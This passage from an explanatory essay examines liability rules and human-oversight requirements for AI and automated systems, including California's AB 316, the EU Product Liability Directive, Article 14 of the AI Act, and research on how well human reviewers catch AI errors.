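Human sign-off suits lawyers because they can check a citation against a source that does not depend on the chatbot. After the December interruption, Amazon began to require a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. That fits Amazon's explanation, since a second engineer may notice permissions that are too wide. Reviewing everything an agent does would be much harder. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who spends a minute on each will work for more than three hours a day and see one dangerous change a week. Bainbridge's operators had much the same job, watching a display on which almost nothing happened. It would be better to have the software block only the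 few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a live system, until a reviewer approves them.

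## Liability and oversight rules: what each explanation makes people do

The person or company best placed to prevent a failure may not do so if prevention costs money and someone else pays for the harm. Liability rules determine who pays. If courts blame operators, operators have a reason to be more careful, and if courts blame the design, makers have a reason to improve it. Some newer laws require a person to oversee the machine instead of relying on this incentive.

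### An invented example

Suppose a system causes 100 losses a year, each of $1 million. Operators could watch it more closely, for instance by working shorter shifts, which would cost them $5 million a year and prevent 10 losses. The maker could redesign it for $20 million a year and prevent 60. Both precautions are worth taking, since each prevents more harm than it costs. But each side compares the cost of its precaution with the money it would save for itself, which depends on who pays for the losses.

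If operators pay for everything, vigilance saves them $10 million, so they choose it. The maker saves nothing by redesigning the system, so it doesn't. If the maker pays for everything, the redesign saves it $60 million, but operators have no financial reason to spend $5 million on vigilance.

Now suppose that courts always assign 67 percent of the fault to operators and 33 percent to the maker, as the jury did in the Benavides case. Vigilance saves operators $6.7 million, which is still more than it costs. The redesign saves the maker 33 percent of $60 million, or $19.8 million. That is $200,000 less than the redesign costs, so the maker does not redesign.

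| Who pays for the losses | Operators more vigilant? | Maker redesigns? | Losses left | Losses plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators pay 100% | Yes | No | 90 | $95 million |
| Maker pays 100% | No | Yes | 40 | $60 million |
| Operators 67%, maker 33% | Yes | No | 90 | $95 million |
| Operators 60%, maker 40% | Yes | Yes | 30 | $55 million |

Under the 67/33 split, losses are as high as when operators pay for everything, even though the maker pays $29.7 million a year in damages. Moving one more percentage point of fault to the maker would lead to the redesign and save $40 million a year overall. A jury has no way of knowing this, because it judges one crash and isn't asked to predict what the maker will do next.

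The example assumes that the two precautions prevent different losses, that failures don't hurt the maker's reputation, and that courts award no punitive damages.

The precautions may overlap. If vigilant operators catch a tenth of whatever failures occur, and a redesign leaves only 40 losses, vigilance prevents 4 of them and costs more than it saves. A redesign alone is then the best result, and it is what happens when the maker bears all the losses. A redesign could also make operators complacent. If they start to miss 15 failures they used to catch, the redesign prevents a net 45 losses, and it saves the maker money only if the maker bears more than 44 percent of the losses.

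Reputation can give the maker a reason to redesign. Under the 67/33 split, the maker will redesign if failures also cost it a little over $200,000 a year in lost sales. Buyers who pay for the losses should also be willing to pay more for a safer system, since a $20 million redesign would save them $60 million. This is the best argument for leaving liability with operators. It applies reasonably well to airlines, which can compare aircraft and negotiate, but less well to drivers who don't expect to crash.

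Punitive damages have a similar effect, and an average of about $3,400 per loss would be enough to make the maker redesign. But large awards can also make a company spend too much on safety or withdraw a useful product. A maker that always had to pay six times its 33 percent share would be willing to spend almost $119 million to prevent $60 million of losses.

Another assumption, that the maker's share stays at 33 percent whatever it does, matters at least as much. Courts usually base the share on fault, which a better design may reduce. If juries stopped blaming the maker altogether after a $20 million redesign, the maker would save the whole $29.7 million and so would choose to redesign. A 33 percent verdict may therefore be enough to change a design if the maker expects the change to protect it in the next case.

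### California's ban on blaming the AI

California legislators reasoned similarly about incentives when they considered the bill AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an early draft, argues that the risk of liability makes people act reasonably, while immunity discourages careful planning. Legislators worried that a company might avoid liability by blaming the machine, as Air Canada had tried to do with its chatbot.

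Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies only to civil lawsuits, and it leaves the defendant's other arguments alone:

| What the defendant argues | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The AI acted by itself, so we are not responsible | No |
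| Our system did not cause the harm | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen the harm | Yes |
| The user or another company was at fault | Yes |

CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) reproduces an invented case from the legislature's analysis that illustrates the difference. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing how it responds to construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. Without AB 316, the company might have argued that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause that broke the link between the poor testing and the injury. The company can no longer argue this, but it can still argue that the carmaker was partly at fault for not including a manual override.

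AB 316 probably has little direct effect. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument it bans. The final votes were 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 38 to 0 in the Senate, which would be surprising for a law that changed who normally wins such lawsuits.

The law also doesn't stop a company from blaming the user. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read an early draft as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence of other people's fault. Legislators then added the clause that protects such evidence. OpenAI can therefore still argue in cases like *Raine* that the user got around its safeguards, or that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Since companies can no longer blame the machine, some may try harder to blame the user.

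The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) states the law's principle that the question in any such lawsuit is which people or companies should be responsible. This leaves open whether to blame the operator or the automation, and rules out only the claim that the automation was at fault and nobody is responsible for it. The law also applies to operators. A lawyer sued by a client over invented citations can't argue that the chatbot made them up by itself, but can argue that the chatbot's maker shares the fault.

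The hardest cases will be those in which an AI system does something new. Defendants can't escape liability by saying that the AI acted by itself, but they may have a defense if nobody could have foreseen what it would do, so a good lawyer will try to present the AI's independence as evidence that its actions were unforeseeable. The Assembly committee expected that some actions of AI systems would eventually not be traceable to any human design choice, and thought the law could matter most in those cases. Courts will have to decide how much a company should foresee about a system it built to act without detailed instructions.

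Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies to keep records of their tests, monitoring and human oversight, and to check who pays for losses under their contracts with AI suppliers. Better records may lead to safer products, because a company that has to write down its test results is more likely to read them. The contracts could work against this. If a small clinic agrees to cover all losses caused by its supplier's software, the supplier has less reason to fix the software, and the clinic can't fix it itself.

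### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products put on the market from December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. An AI system that the maker substantially changes after that date, through an update or through its continued learning, will probably count as a new product.

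The directive imposes strict liability, so injured people have to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it (European Parliament, *New Product Liability Directive*).

Under the EU directive, software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet. This settles for Europe much of what OpenAI and the families suing it are still arguing about in California. But information does not count as a product. A chatbot's false statement might count only as information, so a person injured after following its advice may have to show that the chatbot's design was unsafe.

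A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's introductory notes, which guide courts in reading it, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine user's loss of concentration or the way children can be expected to behave. A carmaker would find it hard to argue that a driver's brief lapse of attention was unforeseeable, but it would have a much better case if the driver was drunk and far over the speed limit.

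Warnings and terms of use offer manufacturers little protection. According to the introductory notes, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. A user's breach of the terms could still be evidence that the user was at fault.

Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If a third party was partly at fault, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of it from the third party.

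Suppose a driver looks at a phone while using a defective driver assistance system and is 67 percent at fault for a crash that causes $1 million of harm. If the driver is hurt, a court might award the driver $330,000, or nothing. If a pedestrian is hurt, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian $1 million and can at best try to recover $670,000 from the driver. If the driver can pay only $70,000, the manufacturer bears the remaining $930,000.

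This would change the result in the invented example. If all the victims were bystanders and the manufacturer could recover nothing from operators, a redesign would save it $60 million instead of $19.8 million, but operators would have less reason to stay vigilant. The rule helps victims, who don't have to collect from a driver with no money, but it makes the manufacturer pay for some harm that a court would otherwise assign to the driver.

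Proving a defect should also become easier. If a case is so technical that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove one, a court must presume a defect as long as the person shows that it is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. An injured person doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to rely on these rules.

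The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that people don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by AI systems, such as the fare that Jake Moffatt overpaid. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defense.

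As in California, it is unclear how that defense applies to an AI system that behaves in ways its maker did not expect. The introductory notes say that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm. The company may reply that it could not have discovered the particular problem, but the notes make that reply harder to accept, since the company already knew that such behavior was possible when it sold the product.

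### Article 14 of the AI Act

Liability rules let companies decide how to prevent harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires one particular precaution, which is that people must be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. These include, according to National Law Review, systems used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do:

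- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

The system's supplier must make this possible, either by building in suitable controls or by telling the organization that uses the system what to do. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

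Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits the automation explanation better than most rules about human oversight, because it starts with the system's design and also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. But according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the Act's duties for those who use a system do not extend to personal use, so someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has no assigned overseer.

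The list covers two of the three questions in the test of control used for moral crumple zones: whether overseers can find out that something is wrong, and whether they have the authority to act. It leaves out the third, whether they have enough time. A recruiter who has to approve 400 rankings of job applicants by Friday may understand the software perfectly and have a working stop button, but still be unable to check the rankings. Regulators could sensibly read a time requirement into the general rule that oversight must be effective.

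The requirement to remain aware of over-reliance is the weakest item. A 2010 review of the research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent people from over-relying on automated advice, and that experts did it too. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on the supplier does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance, and expects the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company gave its staff a leaflet about over-reliance, but can't easily check whether they were aware of it while they were working.

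Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
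| Systems for public authorities already on the market before these dates | August 2, 2030 |

Other systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company has some reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. Aviation has separate rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The amending regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it, so overseers may get less preparation than Article 14 seems to assume.

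In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company can't avoid the high-risk category under this draft just by adding a person to the process. The firm also warns that general-purpose chatbots and agents could count as high-risk if their documentation does not consistently rule out high-risk uses.

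### Whether people can do what oversight rules ask

The policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms for the best-known criticism of such rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a law journal in 2022). Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required meaningful human involvement.

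Green argued that these policies have two flaws. First, the vast majority of the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies call for. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The second flaw follows from the first. Officials who believe a human overseer will catch an algorithm's mistakes may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, and the companies and agencies responsible for it face less pressure when it goes wrong.

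In the invented example, an oversight rule is like a law that requires operators to spend $5 million on vigilance. It leaves 90 losses at best, and 100 if people can't stay vigilant. If regulators treat the overseer as a sufficient safeguard, nobody asks for the redesign that would prevent 60 of them.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. This moves responsibility from the overseer to the institution. It would also take longer and cost more, so agencies might keep using older methods that are worse than the algorithm.

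Defenders of human oversight reply that an overseer doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. Someone who catches 30 percent of serious errors is better than nobody if the errors they introduce do less harm than the ones they catch would have done. Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. A person refused a benefit may want somebody who can listen to an explanation, correct an obvious mistake and answer for the decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that the OECD's principles also support oversight as a way to deal with misuse and unintended uses.

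These are good reasons to have a person involved, but they don't answer Green's objection about false security. An official who listens to complaints can correct some mistakes after they happen. That doesn't justify telling the public that a person checks every decision beforehand, if the person approves nearly all of them after a few seconds each.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone gave Green's first claim some support. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, a common unit for comparing results from different tests. A positive number means the combination did better.

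| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but where the AI alone was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse. These losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks, which are what most oversight rules cover.

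These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because most of them used AI systems much weaker than today's. Later research is mixed. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 American doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases, and access to GPT-4 helped them very little. Doctors who could use it had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who could not, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

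A Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång, covering more than 100,000 women having mammograms, had a much better result. Normally two radiologists read each scan, but for half of the women, software estimated the risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists in that group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The trial did not test the software alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on it. But it does show that radiologists can do better with AI than without it when the software directs their attention to the cases that need it most.

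As AI systems improve, they will outperform their overseers at more tasks, and the meta-analysis suggests that the overseers' corrections will then lower average accuracy more often. But some errors do more harm than others, so average accuracy is not always the right measure. If software makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer corrects 20 of them but wrongly overrules 40 good decisions, the total rises to 70 errors. The reviewer is still well worth having if each of the 20 would have been a wrongful arrest and each of the 40 only delays a case by a day.

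An organization can test how well its overseers catch errors. Airport security services already test baggage screeners, using software that adds images of fake weapons to some of the X-rays. An employer could plant 100 known errors among the recommendations that its reviewers check. If they caught only 30, it would know that it needed a different safeguard for the kinds of errors they missed.
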